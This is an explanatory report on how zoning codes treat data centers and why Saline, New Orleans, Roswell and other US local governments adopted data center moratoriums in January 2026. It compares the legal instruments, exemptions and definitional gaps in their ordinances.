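# Zoning gaps and the local data center moratoriums of January 2026

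## How does zoning decide where a data center may be built?

A data center moratorium is a temporary halt on accepting, reviewing or approving applications to build data centers, the buildings that house the computers behind internet services and artificial intelligence. In January 2026, the City of Saline in Michigan, New Orleans in Louisiana and Roswell in Georgia paused new data centers, as did other local governments in the United States. Officials in each place said they did so because the local zoning code lacked a definition of a data center, standards for one, or both. Planners call this a zoning gap. *Q4 2026 Data Center Activity Report* (Hispa, 2026), a survey from the land-data company LandGate, later mapped more than 400 moratorium measures of varying status across 42 states.

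Zoning is local law that controls what owners may do with their land. Cities, townships and counties enact it under powers their states grant them.

### The parts of a zoning code

A zoning code consists of a map and a text, both of which are law. The map divides the community into districts, typically residential, commercial, industrial and agricultural. According to the University of Wisconsin Extension's *Zoning Districts and Regulations*, the text sets uniform rules for each district, including which land uses are permitted, conditionally permitted or prohibited.

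Most codes put those rules in a table of permitted uses. Each row names a use (a church, a bakery, a warehouse), each column names a district, and a letter in the cell gives the status of that use in that district. A use with no row is an unlisted use. A separate chapter defines what each row covers, so whether "warehouse" includes a hall full of computer servers can depend on a few words written decades ago to describe the storage of goods.

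The text also contains standards that a building must meet once its use is allowed. Minimum lot sizes, maximum heights and setbacks (the distances a building must keep from its lot lines) apply to everything in a district. Other standards apply to a single use. For example, a code may require a buffer (a strip of planting, a wall or open land) between a factory and the nearest houses, but not between an office and houses. Some codes also have overlay districts, which add rules for part of the map. The University of Wisconsin–Stevens Point's *The Zoning Ordinance* (2023) gives shorelands, wellheads and airports as the usual cases. Prince William County, Virginia, has an overlay that steers data centers toward land that already has the necessary infrastructure.

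### Three routes to approval

Suppose a developer with an option to buy 40 acres in a light-industrial district wants to build a data center there. The route to a permit depends on the zoning code's table of uses.

If the table lists data centers as permitted in that district, they are a by-right use. The developer files plans, and the zoning administrator, a member of the local government's staff, must approve them if they meet the written standards. No elected official votes, and there is usually no public hearing. Charlie Nichols, the planning director of Linn County, Iowa, writes for the American Planning Association in *The Physical Footprint of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that neighbors may learn of a 100-megawatt campus only when the bulldozers arrive. The elected council exercises its control earlier, when it writes the standards. Fairfax County, Virginia, for example, permits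 data centers by right in selected industrial and commercial districts but imposes buffers, size limits and restrictions near transit, according to the National League of Cities (2025).

If the table lists data centers as a conditional use (also called a special use, special land use or special exception), local officials must decide on each project individually. The developer files the same plans, often with studies of noise, water or traffic. Staff write a report, and the planning commission, a board whose members the council or mayor normally appoints, holds a public hearing. Who makes the final decision varies from place to place. Brainerd, Minnesota, has adopted rules under which the planning commission grants the permit, while Atlanta has adopted rules under which the city council reviews each project's plans for water, energy and noise. Harrisonburg, Virginia, used to allow data centers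 by right in its industrial zones but now requires special use permits there, which gives officials more control over where they are built.

That control has limits, since a conditional use permit is supposed to be decided on standards in the code. *Data Center Zoning Considerations* (Anema, 2026), a land-use lawyer's presentation to Michigan township officials, recommends these permits but advises townships to write measurable standards that a developer can meet. Nichols would rather put noise caps and similar requirements directly into the code, because case-by-case permits can lengthen timelines, create uncertainty and repeat reviews that the utilities already carry out. Both want the numbers in writing before an application arrives. A code can also combine the two routes. Fairfax County allows data centers by right up to a set floor area and requires a special exception above it.

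The third route is to change the law, for a developer whose district does not allow data centers at all. A rezoning changes the map for one site, for instance from agricultural to industrial. A text amendment changes the wording of the code and, according to the City of Mount Holly, North Carolina, affects every property the wording covers. The City of Fayetteville's *Rezoning, Conditional Zoning, & Special Use Permits* describes a typical rezoning procedure, in which the owner files an application with a deed and a fee, staff review it and schedule a hearing, and the city mails notices to the neighbors and posts a sign on the land. The planning commission usually makes a recommendation, and the elected council votes. Because the vote is legislative, the council has broad discretion and can refuse a project that staff checking plans would have had to approve.

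A rezoning helps only if some other district allows the use. If the table has no row for data centers, moving the 40 acres to another district does not solve the developer's problem. The developer can then request a text amendment or ask the zoning administrator to treat the data center as a listed use. Nichols reports that planners sometimes classify data centers as warehousing, light industry or public utilities. If staff classify a data center as a warehouse, and warehouses are a by-right use, a project with the electrical load of a city can be approved with only an administrative check.

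None of these routes covers everything a data center needs. State agencies or the utilities themselves often approve transmission lines, substations and power plants under separate rules, so a council may be voting on a building while other bodies decide on its power supply.

### How a data center differs from a warehouse

A data center is any room or building that houses information technology equipment. The University of Michigan's *What Michigan Local Governments Should Know About Data Centers* (2026) lists the main parts: servers that store and process information, networking equipment that connects them to the internet, equipment that protects them from power fluctuations, and systems that control temperature and humidity. A small business may keep its data center in a closet. Large data centers are boxy, sometimes windowless buildings, and many look like warehouses from the road.

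Zoning rules written for warehouses often don't suit data centers. Miet (2024), in *Local Guidelines for Data Center Development*, a guide from the Urban Land Institute, a land-use research organization, notes that height limits are a common obstacle because even a single-story data center starts at around 30 feet tall. Data centers also need fewer parking spaces and plumbing fixtures than industrial codes typically require. A developer who has to follow a warehouse's parking rule must either build unneeded spaces or apply for a variance, an exception to the code for one site.

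The parking goes unused because few people work in the building. The data center company Switch has a building of more than 700,000 square feet in Gaines Township, Michigan. According to Anema, Switch promised 103 jobs there by December 2021 but reported 43 that month; in June 2025 the building had 46 workers, roughly one for every 15,000 square feet.

Unlike a warehouse, a data center has electrical and mechanical equipment outdoors, including cooling machinery that runs day and night. It also has backup generators for power failures, which usually burn diesel or natural gas. The University of Michigan guide reports that noise is among the main complaints of people living near the data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia, and that some of the nuisance comes from sound too low in frequency to hear. Some large sites also evaporate hundreds of thousands of gallons of water a day for cooling.

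The difference is greatest in electricity demand. Nichols cites a federal advisory board's finding that older hyperscale data centers, the very large kind that major internet and AI companies use, typically had grid connections of 20 to 50 megawatts (MW), while utilities now receive requests for 300 to 1,000 MW at a single campus. A 300 MW campus running around the clock would use about as much electricity in a year as 250,000 American homes.

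Warehouse zoning rules fit data centers poorly. They regulate parking for more workers than a data center has, and they were not written to address large electrical loads or machinery that hums all night beside a property line.

Data centers also vary so much that a single rule for all of them is hard to write. Roswell's planning staff, in a report for the city's review of its code, sorted them into four classes by electrical load. Nichols uses similar class names but sorts by floor area.

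| Class | Electrical load (Roswell staff) | Typical floor area (Nichols) |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | Up to 1 MW | A few hundred to a few thousand square feet |
| Enterprise | 1 to 7.5 MW | About 5,000 to 50,000 square feet, sometimes more |
| Colocation | 7.5 to 90 MW | About 50,000 to 600,000 square feet |
| Hyperscale | Above the colocation class | Hundreds of thousands of square feet per building; a campus can exceed one million |

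An edge data center is small, often the size of a shipping container. An enterprise data center serves the company or university that runs it, and a colocation data center rents space to many tenants. Nichols estimates 5,000 to 12,000 square feet of building for each megawatt of computing load, which would put a 90 MW site between 450,000 and just over one million square feet. Sources apply the size labels differently. The University of Michigan guide starts the hyperscale class at 10,000 square feet and 5,000 servers, a floor area that would be modest for an enterprise data center on Nichols's scale. A code that restricts "hyperscale" data centers without giving a size threshold would leave staff to guess which projects it covers.

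### Why proposals multiplied in 2025 and 2026

Demand for AI computing is the main cause. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of the companies' accounts. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put five technology companies' planned infrastructure spending for the year at up to $828 billion. Not all of that money goes into American data centers, but the number of new projects has risen too. Hispa found 819 new US projects announced from January through October 2026, compared with 764 in all of 2025, and 3,045 projects in development.

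State tax policy has influenced where developers look. Thirty-six states offer tax incentives for new data centers. Michigan exempted large ones from its sales and use taxes in December 2024, and the Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Local Government Considerations in Hyperscale Data Center Development* (2026) traces the state's wave of hyperscale proposals to that law. Developers also want land near a transmission line with spare capacity and a good fiber-optic connection, which can lead them to rural townships and small cities that have never had to regulate a data center. WSB Radio reported in early 2026 that a University of Georgia study had counted more than 60 data centers operating in Georgia, 35 under construction and plans for nearly 250 more.

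Many of these planned data centers will probably never be built. In *Mapped*, Sergent (2026) used data from the research company Cleanview to show that planned data centers would raise the country's 13,200 MW of capacity more than sevenfold, but thought it unlikely that all of the more than 3,000 projects on Cleanview's full list would go ahead. About 450 of them had no completion date. Planning offices still have to process the applications they receive, even if the projects are never built.

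### What a moratorium stops

A local government that finds a gap in its code can amend it, but drafting, hearings and votes take months, and a developer can file an application in the meantime. A moratorium is meant to cover that interval. SEMCOG's *What is a Data Center?*, guidance from southeast Michigan's regional planning body, describes a moratorium as a prohibition on a land use until the local government has developed and adopted rules for it. The missing rules are the reason for a moratorium, but the power to impose one must come from state law or a city charter.

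A moratorium can block new applications, approvals, or both. Roswell's adopted ordinance blocked both, WSB-TV reported. Refusing applications matters because in some states a developer who files a complete application gains the right to a decision under the rules in force that day. If a city in one of those states kept accepting applications and only delayed its decisions, its new rules might not apply to the projects that prompted them.

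A moratorium normally does not affect existing data centers or land uses it does not name. It may also exempt smaller data centers. A draft ordinance on the agenda of the City of Savannah, Georgia, covers data centers of 10 MW or more and the conversion of warehouses and other industrial buildings of at least 200,000 square feet. The draft also contains criteria for exceptions, a clause on vested rights and an automatic end date. The zoning code does not change during a moratorium, so if the council adopts nothing before the end date, the old code applies again with the same gap.

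A vested right is a developer's right to proceed under the rules in force before a change. It is meant to protect someone who has relied on the law, by obtaining a permit and starting to build, from losing the investment because a council later changes the rules. States differ on when the right begins. Some grant it once the developer files a complete application, while others require a building permit and substantial construction work. Moratoriums adopted on the same day could therefore stop a project in one state but not an identical one in another.

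Local governments can also protect projects that have no vested right. In March 2025, Loudoun County's board ended by-right approval for data centers in several industrial districts, but it also adopted a separate resolution that let certain applications accepted before February 12 of that year continue without the newly required special exception.

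## What did Saline, New Orleans and Roswell adopt in January 2026?

The city councils of Saline, New Orleans and Roswell each voted unanimously for a data center moratorium in January 2026, within 16 days of one another. They used different legal instruments, and the link to a zoning gap is clearer in Saline and New Orleans than in Roswell. None of the cities had a known data center application on file at the time, so no vested right was obviously at stake. Saline's mayor had taken calls about land outside the city limits, a company in New Orleans had met with neighbors but had not applied, and nobody named a project in Roswell.

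### The City of Saline

Saline, Michigan, a small city south of Ann Arbor, borders Saline Township, a separate government with its own board. In January 2026 a large data center known as Stargate was under construction in the township. Council member Jim Dell'Orco pointed to the township's experience when he called a moratorium in the city "a wise move."

On January 12, Saline's city council adopted a resolution imposing a one-year moratorium on data centers. Chris Atkin, the community development director, told the council that the zoning ordinance contained nothing directly related to data centers (The Saline Post, 2026). The resolution, quoted in part in The Sun Times News' *City of Saline Passes Temporary Data Center Moratorium* (2026), bars the city from approving, considering or accepting data centers for review during the year. City staff must use the time to study the law and bring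 the council a plan for amending the zoning ordinance, the wider city code or both. City Manager Dan Swallow said the council could in theory extend the moratorium, but only if it could show progress toward new rules.

Saline's moratorium does not affect existing uses or projects the city had already approved, according to Saline Summit's *Saline City Council Enacts One-Year Moratorium on Data Centers*. Council members raised concerns from residents elsewhere in Michigan about electricity and water use, cooling noise, compatibility with neighboring land and strain on infrastructure.

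Mayor Brian Marl supported the moratorium even though he said the city had no parcel big enough for a data center like the one planned in Saline Township. He was concerned about annexation, in which a city brings neighboring land inside its limits. Marl said Fortune 100 companies had called in 2025 about developing large parcels next to the city and then seeking annexation and the use of its utilities. Annexed land would normally come under the city's zoning, which had no rules for data centers. The calls had led to nothing by the day of the vote, according to *Saline City Council expected to pass data center moratorium* (Meerschaert, 2026). The moratorium also covers any new data center within the existing city limits, including smaller ones.

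Dell'Orco also wanted the city to use the year to consider the effects of related businesses, such as battery storage and alternative energy companies, which he expected the township's data center to attract to nearby business parks.

The city attorney had not reviewed the resolution. Atkin, a planning official, told the council that staff had drafted it from other communities' moratorium resolutions, and he assured members that it would hold up if a data center company sued. Using a resolution carries some risk, however. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a survey of moratorium law and practice in all 50 states, finds that most states require an ordinance and that the wrong legal form can void a moratorium.

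### The proposal in New Orleans East

The New Orleans moratorium began with a proposal from MS Solar Grid Data, a company founded in early 2024 that aims to build solar-powered data centers. It wanted to build one near Interstate 10 and Read Boulevard in New Orleans East. In December 2025 it held the neighborhood meeting that the city requires before a developer applies for a zoning change. According to WTOP's *New Orleans City Council bans data centers for a year* (2026), the company told residents in a letter that it was seeking to rezone two plots from single-family residential to commercial for a "two-phase commercial technology data center." The project's electricity and water needs were unknown because the company had submitted no plans.

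The council could have stopped this project by refusing to rezone the site. A moratorium mattered more for land elsewhere in the city that already had commercial zoning. The zoning ordinance did not define data centers, and council members feared that a developer could apply to build one under another use. WWNO's *New Orleans City Council bans data center development for a year* (2026) gives the example of "office space with computers." The fear had some basis in the New Orleans East plan, which a local television report had described as a "prefabricated office building for computers," according to Axios' *New Orleans City Council moves toward data center ban* (2026). Council President JP Morrell also wanted to avoid repeating the city's experience with short-term rentals, which it regulated only after they had become widespread.

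City zoning officials had read the ordinance more strictly. According to the New Orleans City Planning Commission's *City Planning Commission Staff Report* (2026), the Chief Zoning Official found that the ordinance did not provide for data centers and that the city would need a text amendment to define them and decide which districts could allow them. On that reading, an applicant who openly proposed a data center could not get approval unless the council changed the text. Morrell's loophole would therefore mainly help an applicant who called the building something else. Whether an unlisted use is already prohibited depends on the code and on state law.

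### Two motions and an immediate hold

The council met in special session on January 28 and passed two motions 6-0. Morrell and Jason Hughes, whose district includes much of New Orleans East, sponsored both.

Motion M-26-62 concerned the permanent rules. One of its recitals states that the zoning ordinance "does not currently address Data Centers." The motion directed the City Planning Commission to hold a hearing on how to define data centers, whether any district should permit them by right or conditionally, and what standards should apply, including density limits, soundproofing and safety measures. It also acknowledged that the city could permit some data centers under appropriate controls. Morrell described a narrower aim at the meeting, saying the city was creating a process "to actively prohibit" data centers.

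Motion M-26-63, as summarized on the New Orleans City Council's *Special Meeting of the City Council* (2026) agenda, orders only another hearing on the moratorium. The planning commission was to recommend whether to create a Data Center Interim Zoning District, the city's legal form for a temporary restriction while it studies permanent rules. For one year, the district would bar the city from issuing occupational licenses to data centers or otherwise permitting them to operate. The council could not create the district that day because an interim zoning district is an amendment to the zoning ordinance, and the planning commission must make a recommendation on every text amendment before the council acts.

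The hold nevertheless began at once. The New Orleans City Council (2026) announced after the vote that the motions "now place a moratorium on these uses" while the planning commission held its hearings. *Louisiana Moratoria* (2026), a page from the inventory that accompanies Bommarito's survey, classifies M-26-63 as both a proposed interim zoning district and a hold on permits. The motion thus began the process of enacting a temporary law and stopped approvals in the meantime.

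New Orleans had created interim districts in stages before. Zoneomics' *Temporary Prohibitions*, which reproduces part of the zoning ordinance, records one that began with Motion M-16-75, went to the planning commission as Zoning Docket 38/16 and became an ordinance on September 20, 2016. The data center district was still at the planning commission stage in April 2026, although the council described it in another motion that month as already "in place."

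Because there are two stages, the one-year term has two possible start dates. Under the January agenda, the year runs from the adoption of the motion, so the moratorium would end on January 28, 2027. The planning staff wrote in July that the year would start with the later ordinance, although the restriction had been in effect since the motion passed. By that count, the moratorium would last more than a year. The city charter also allows an extension, which *Louisiana Moratoria* gives as a single period of 180 days.

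### What the New Orleans moratorium covers

The interim district applies to all new data centers citywide. Its definition covers any room, building or group of buildings used primarily to house and operate servers, network equipment or data storage, along with the supporting cooling and electrical equipment. It includes colocation, enterprise, cloud and hyperscale data centers, as well as data mining facilities. It excludes server rooms and telecommunications rooms that serve another main use and occupy less than 2,000 square feet. A hospital planning a 3,000-square-foot server room would therefore appear to fall under the moratorium.

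The planning staff found online listings for at least four data centers already in downtown office buildings. The staff thought such small facilities had limited effects on their surroundings, except that they bring fewer workers to downtown streets than most businesses do.

Council members gave several reasons besides the missing definition. Vice President Matthew Willard cited the cost of electricity and the amount of water data centers use. Lesli Harris said that companies often place data centers in Black and Brown communities, where they cause environmental, economic and health harm. Morrell argued that New Orleans had too little land, especially industrial land, for them. *Louisiana Moratoria* also lists concerns about generator noise, air quality and grid reliability.

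Some of the sharpest critics at the meeting wanted a permanent ban. Osarumwense Adun, an opponent of the motions, argued that defining data centers would make it easier for a later council to allow them. Angelle Bradford Rosenberg, who chairs the Sierra Club's Delta Chapter, asked why the council did not ban them outright and worried that the appeals process would provide a back door. Morrell replied that the city could not ban a use it had not defined, and that city law required an appeals process. The critics were right that defining a use can lead a city to allow it as well as to ban it. In July the planning staff proposed conditional approval for small and medium data centers.

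MS Solar Grid Data gave up its plan within hours of the vote. WWNO reported that the developer "pulled his zoning permit," although the planning commission's director, Robert Rivers, had told the council that the company had not applied for anything. According to WRNO's *New Orleans City Council Bans Development Of Data Centers* (2026), the company said it would build in another parish (Louisiana's equivalent of a county). Supporters of the project said the council had voted against jobs and prosperity.

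### Roswell

Roswell, a suburb north of Atlanta, adopted an emergency moratorium on new data centers on January 12, the same day Saline adopted its moratorium. Roswell's mayor and council had recently taken office. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Roswell approves temporary moratorium on new data centers* (2026) reported that the moratorium would last 90 days, through April 12.

The measure appears to have been a resolution, although WSB-TV called it an ordinance. Threecap's *Mayor and Council Regular Meeting* (2026), a summary of the city's minutes, records that the council extended the moratorium by 95 days in March through a resolution.

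Roswell assigned its Community Development Department to review the Unified Development Code, which contains the city's zoning rules, and recommend changes. FOX 5 Atlanta and WSB-TV describe the moratorium as time to consider new standards, and neither mentions a missing definition. The reported reason was therefore a possible need for standards, a less specific zoning gap than the one Atkin described in Saline.

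Staff were also to examine electricity and water use, the power grid and environmental effects. *Georgia Moratoria* (2026), the Georgia page of the inventory, also lists concern about the Chattahoochee River watershed and identifies no particular project in the city. Roswell officials told WSB Radio that the moratorium would not necessarily lead to new restrictions or a permanent ban.

| | City of Saline, Michigan | New Orleans, Louisiana | Roswell, Georgia |
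|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2026 | January 12 | January 28 | January 12 |
| Vote | Unanimous | 6-0 | Unanimous |
| Instrument | Adopted resolution | Two adopted motions, with an ordinance to follow | Adopted emergency measure, apparently a resolution |
| Initial length | One year | One year | 90 days |
| What it stops | Acceptance, consideration and approval | Occupational licenses and other approvals | Applications and approvals |
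| Reported exemptions | Existing uses and approved projects | Accessory server rooms under 2,000 square feet | None beyond the limit to new data centers |
| Trigger | Construction in Saline Township and calls about annexation | The MS Solar Grid Data proposal | No named project |
| Reported gap | Nothing in the zoning ordinance on data centers | No definition, permitted districts or standards | Possible need for new standards |

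### Other moratoriums that month

Griffin, a city south of Atlanta, gave a reason similar to Saline's for its moratorium. Its governing body voted 7-0 on January 13 to stop permits and applications for 180 days for "technological facilities," a category that includes data centers and cryptocurrency mining. The resolution stated that Griffin's development code did not specifically allow these facilities, either by right or by special use permit, WSB-TV reported. The resolution also noted that many other Georgia cities and counties had imposed moratoriums while they wrote rules. Staff planned to address power, water, noise and traffic.

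In their resolution, Griffin's officials described data centers as a legitimate land use that the city could regulate but not prohibit altogether. Unlike Morrell, they did not present the moratorium as a step toward a ban.

In early January, the city council of Northville, Michigan, unanimously adopted a 12-month moratorium on data centers and similar industrial facilities, although no application was pending. WXYZ's *Northville City Council unanimously approves 12-month data center moratorium* (2026) reported that officials would consider amending the zoning ordinance to address "potential gaps." The Eagle's *Northville approves moratorium on data center construction* (2026) traces the vote to public opposition to a proposed hyperscale data center in Lyon Township and another in Van Buren Township. Justin Quagliata, Northville's community development director, said the council wanted to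 act before an application arrived and potentially prevent "an unwanted use."

Two Michigan townships acted on January 28, both by ordinance. Sylvan Township's *An Ordinance to Enact a Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) stops the township from accepting or processing applications for 180 days or until new rules take effect, whichever comes first. Its findings cite public concern about health, safety and welfare, possible harm to other land uses, and the board's wish for time to study the subject and hear from residents. They also state that Michigan courts have recognized moratoriums as a legitimate way to preserve the status quo while a community plans. The findings do not claim that the township's code lacks a definition or standards for data centers, so the case for a pause would hold even if the code already had some rules that covered them.

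Almira Township's *An Ordinance Imposing a Moratorium on Applications* (2026) begins with findings about water. The township board, which adopted it 5-0, found that residents depend entirely on groundwater and that a hyperscale data center can use up to five million gallons a day, nearly 13 times as much as the township's 3,873 people use. The other findings are that heated discharge water could harm brown trout and cisco, promote algae and reduce the value of lakefront communities that depend on tourism.

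The water comparison uses the upper end of a range, and a data center with closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same fluid, would draw far less. The ordinance presents these findings before it calls data centers a "new land use" for which the planning commission will draft rules. It does not explicitly state that the existing code doesn't cover data centers.

Almira's moratorium lasts six months and can be extended twice by up to three months each time. That allows up to 12 months in total, the time the board expected to need for its new rules. New Orleans's hold was immediate, but Almira's ordinance was to take effect on the eighth day after publication, and the township published it on February 5, more than a week after the vote. The ordinance did not stop developers from applying before it took effect.

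Some governments also limited their moratoriums by size. According to the New Orleans planning staff's review of other cities, the council in Madison, Wisconsin, voted in January on a moratorium for data centers that are larger than 10,000 square feet and are the main use of a property.

### How often officials cited a gap

*Georgia Moratoria* lists five moratoriums that Georgia cities and counties enacted in January 2026, in Covington, Roswell, Griffin, Thomas County and Fayetteville, and summarizes what prompted each. Only Griffin's entry mentions that the code did not include data centers. Covington had received new annexation and development requests, and people there worried that the city treated data centers as a by-right use in industrial zones. Fayetteville had received applications related to data centers. Thomas County had no data center plans but wanted information about electricity,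 jobs and residents' utility bills.

The same page lists 24 Georgia moratoriums enacted from 2025 through April 2026. In three entries, for Griffin, Athens-Clarke County and Bulloch County, the causes include a code that did not address or list data centers. Several others refer more loosely to rules that officials considered inadequate or outdated. These figures probably understate how many codes had a gap, because each entry summarizes the causes in one line and an unlisted use may have seemed less worth recording than a billion-dollar proposal. The inventory also has timing errors, such as showing Roswell's moratorium as expired in April, although the council had extended it in March.

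For the inventory, Bommarito also analyzed 348 moratorium texts covering data centers, solar and wind farms, and battery storage. He found that 59 percent did not define the use they paused and 77 percent contained no exemptions. These percentages are approximate because a language model extracted the features, and the manual review described in *Frequently Asked Questions* covered only place and state names.

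Sylvan Township's ordinance doesn't define "data center," and Almira Township's pauses "regular and hyperscale" data centers without giving a size for either. New Orleans did include a definition and a floor-area limit in its interim district.

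## What does it mean in law when a zoning code does not mention data centers?

A zoning code that never mentions data centers can still prohibit them, or it can allow them under another use category. The outcome depends on which uses the code lists and how it treats unlisted ones. In some cities, a moratorium is therefore all that prevents a data center from getting a permit, while in others it mostly repeats a prohibition already in the code.

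### Three kinds of gap

Some zoning codes prohibit any use they do not list. Roswell's planning staff reported that their city's code works this way, citing section 9.1.2.B of the Unified Development Code, and New Orleans's zoning officials had read their ordinance the same way. Under such a rule, nobody can approve a data center until the council adds it to the table of uses, so the omission effectively bans data centers without any council debate.

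Other codes have an official decide which listed use is closest to a data center. The Roswell staff gave neighboring Sandy Springs as an example. A data center treated as a warehouse can go wherever warehouses can and must meet the warehouse standards for parking and height, while one treated as an office may be allowed in a different set of districts. Two cities with identical use tables can therefore reach different results, and a developer may not know the answer before asking.

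Such rulings can last for decades. While the New Orleans City Planning Commission's staff were drafting rules in 2026, somebody suggested a separate category for data centers that run on alternative energy. The staff cited a December 2005 zoning interpretation, which had concluded that a facility's energy source does not affect how the city defines its use. Under that interpretation, solar panels would not have put MS Solar Grid Data's project in a separate category.

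In Sterling Heights, a suburb of Detroit, the zoning code allowed data centers but lacked standards for them. City planner Jake Parcell told the council on February 3, 2026 that five zoning districts permitted data centers, with "no regulatory measure in place" to guide their development (Winkelman, 2026, *Sterling Heights puts pause on data centers*). Setbacks and other general standards presumably still applied in those districts. The council unanimously adopted a one-year moratorium at the same meeting.

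Parcell said that Sterling Heights had no room for a hyperscale data center, but that its industrial parcels could hold smaller ones. The city predicted in its background material that enterprise and colocation data centers would soon follow as offshoots of the hyperscale projects planned elsewhere. Council member Barbara Ziarko said she didn't want anyone to think the moratorium was a ban, and the planning department described data centers as a good fit for the city's industrial corridor. The city wanted written rules ready before the first application.

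### Why pause a use that the code already prohibits?

By its own staff's reading of the zoning code, Roswell could have refused a data center application in January 2026 without a moratorium, and so could New Orleans. Cities still have reasons to impose one, though some are stronger than others.

A rule against unlisted uses applies only when no listed use fits, and someone has to decide whether one does. Roswell's code lists two uses that a developer might invoke: "warehouse and distribution," and "computer or data processing," which is a type of office. The second looks more promising, because it could describe a hall full of servers as easily as an office where people work at terminals. The city could object that a building with as few workers for its size as Switch's in Michigan has little in common with an office, and the developer could answer that the building's purpose is to process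 data.

If staff reject the argument, the developer can usually appeal to a local zoning board and then go to court. Courts in many states resolve doubts about a zoning restriction in the landowner's favor. A city that relies on its code not mentioning data centers could therefore lose because of how it worded an entry for another use.

*Planning Commission Regular Meeting*, a summary of minutes from Roswell's planning commission, records that the commission approved a text amendment on "Computer or Data Processing Facilities," with changes to the definition. It lists a separate amendment to the code's section on warehouses and distribution as administratively withdrawn. The commission's vote did not itself change the code, but it suggests that planners did not want to rely on section 9.1.2.B alone.

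A developer could also buy an existing warehouse, keep its classification on paper and fill it with servers. The City of Savannah's draft moratorium covers conversions of large warehouses and industrial buildings, occupied or vacant. Its drafters wrote that this was necessary "to prevent circumvention of the moratorium."

New Orleans already had data centers that its zoning ordinance did not mention. They included facilities in downtown office buildings and, until after Hurricane Ida, one on the third floor of City Hall. These may have opened under earlier rules or as offices. The planning staff could not find out how much space the downtown ones occupied, according to Axios' *New Orleans to consider data centers' future within city* (2026). A spokeswoman for Lumen, which owns one of them, told Axios that the company's facilities "aren't traditional data centers" and called them interconnection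 and colocation sites. Under a code with no definition, a company might reasonably argue on that basis that a new site is something else, but the argument would fail under the city's interim zoning district, whose definition of a data center expressly includes colocation.

A moratorium can stop developers from classifying a data center as a similar use listed in the code only if it identifies the use it is pausing. Most of the moratorium texts in Bommarito's analysis did not define that use. In those places, a developer who calls a building an office can make much the same argument against the moratorium as against the code.

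A developer can also ask the council to change the law through a rezoning or a text amendment, even where the code bars unlisted uses. This possibility is a weaker reason for a moratorium, because the council can vote no. The pause mainly saves staff from processing the request and the council from judging one project before it has decided on its general rules.

A rezoning can matter more when the developer also describes the data center as a similar use that the code does list. New Orleans planning staff described the New Orleans East proposal as a request for a zoning change to permit "offices that would be used as a data center." The change from residential to commercial zoning would have let the company propose an office building there. If the council had approved the change, it might have had no further vote, and staff would have had to decide whether a building full of servers counted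 as an office.

Finally, a landowner may challenge the prohibition itself. In some states, courts can strike down exclusionary zoning, which shuts a lawful land use out of a whole community. This could be a problem for a city whose code does not mention data centers. In Griffin's resolution, officials wrote that the code "does not specifically allow" data centers and similar facilities but acknowledged that the city could not prohibit them altogether, according to WSB-TV (2026). If the code allowed data centers nowhere, it had the same effect as the total ban that officials said they could not impose.

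Griffin's 180-day moratorium left this problem in place, since data centers remained shut out while it lasted. But it gave the city a better defense in court, because the city could argue that the exclusion was temporary and that staff were working on rules. That defense would be weaker if the 180 days passed and the council had adopted nothing.

Pausing a use that the code already prohibits also carries a small risk, because a developer could argue that the city would not have needed a moratorium unless its code allowed data centers. Officials can guard against this by stating in the moratorium that the code prohibits data centers and that the pause does not change that. Griffin's phrase, "does not specifically allow," is more cautious and leaves open the argument that the code allows data centers in general terms.

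### Does defining data centers help to ban them?

New Orleans council president JP Morrell said at the January 28 meeting that "in order to ban data centers you have to define them," according to WTOP, and he warned that leaving a use undefined creates loopholes. WWL's *New Orleans City Council puts temporary pause on data centers* reported that, according to Morrell, the city's legal staff would have to work out the definition. He told the meeting that the council wanted to define data centers quickly "to block this."

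Morrell's claim, taken literally, is wrong for a code that prohibits unlisted uses. Roswell's staff interpreted section 9.1.2.B as prohibiting data centers, though it does not define them. New Orleans's own zoning officials had concluded that the city could not approve a data center under the existing text.

His argument is stronger as a point about enforcement. An official who has to refuse a disguised data center needs a way to recognize it. New Orleans's interim district defines a data center by what the building houses and what the equipment does, so the definition applies even if the applicant calls the building an office. Morrell is also right about codes that already allow data centers. If staff have been approving them as warehouses, the council can prohibit them only by banning warehouses too or by describing which buildings it means.

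Austin, Texas, seems to have taken a similar approach. In December 2026 the city approved regulations for large data centers, and KWBU's *Austin approves regulations for large-scale data centers, sets 'no negative impact' standard* (2026) called the new laws that define them a possible step toward a ban.

But a definition can leave gaps too. The New Orleans planning staff's July draft defined a medium data center as having up to 100,000 square feet and using no more than 20 MW. It prohibited large data centers, defined as those over 100,000 square feet *and* over 20 MW. A 150,000-square-foot data center using 15 MW would be too big for the medium class but would not use enough power to be prohibited as a large one. Such a building is plausible, since Nichols estimates that 150,000 square feet could hold 12.5 to 30 MW of computing load.

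The staff clearly meant to prohibit every large data center. The city could argue that a building in neither class has no row in the table of uses and is therefore still prohibited. But officials would then be arguing from the code's silence again, which the definition was supposed to make unnecessary. Changing "and" to "or" would fix the problem.

Residents who opposed the January motions worried instead that the council was, as Osarumwense Adun told it, "paving a pathway" for a data center after the interim district ended. Opponents of a data center bill in Baltimore have made the same complaint. One critic quoted in *Baltimore residents fight City Council over controversial data center bill* (Alvarez, 2026) compared the bill to preparing the city for "the right vampires" when it could simply refuse to admit any.

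The structure of the New Orleans zoning ordinance partly answers this objection. Definitions are in Article 24, while other articles contain the tables of uses allowed in each district and the standards each use must meet. Adding a definition to Article 24 therefore allows nothing by itself. If the council defined data centers but left their row blank in every district, the ordinance would prohibit them more clearly than it did without the definition.

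The opponents were nevertheless right that a definition would probably come with permission for data centers in some districts. The July draft would have made small data centers, those up to 20,000 square feet and 5 MW, a conditional use in 16 zoning districts and medium ones a conditional use in five. Zoning officials read the existing ordinance as not allowing data centers in any district. The staff also wrote that the amendment would bring nonconforming properties, those that do not comply with current zoning, into conformity, which would apparently give existing downtown data centers a firmer legal footing. When the planning commission took up the matter in March, members of the public had spoken against allowing data centers at all, and one commissioner, Joshi-Gupta, had also expressed concern about allowing them.

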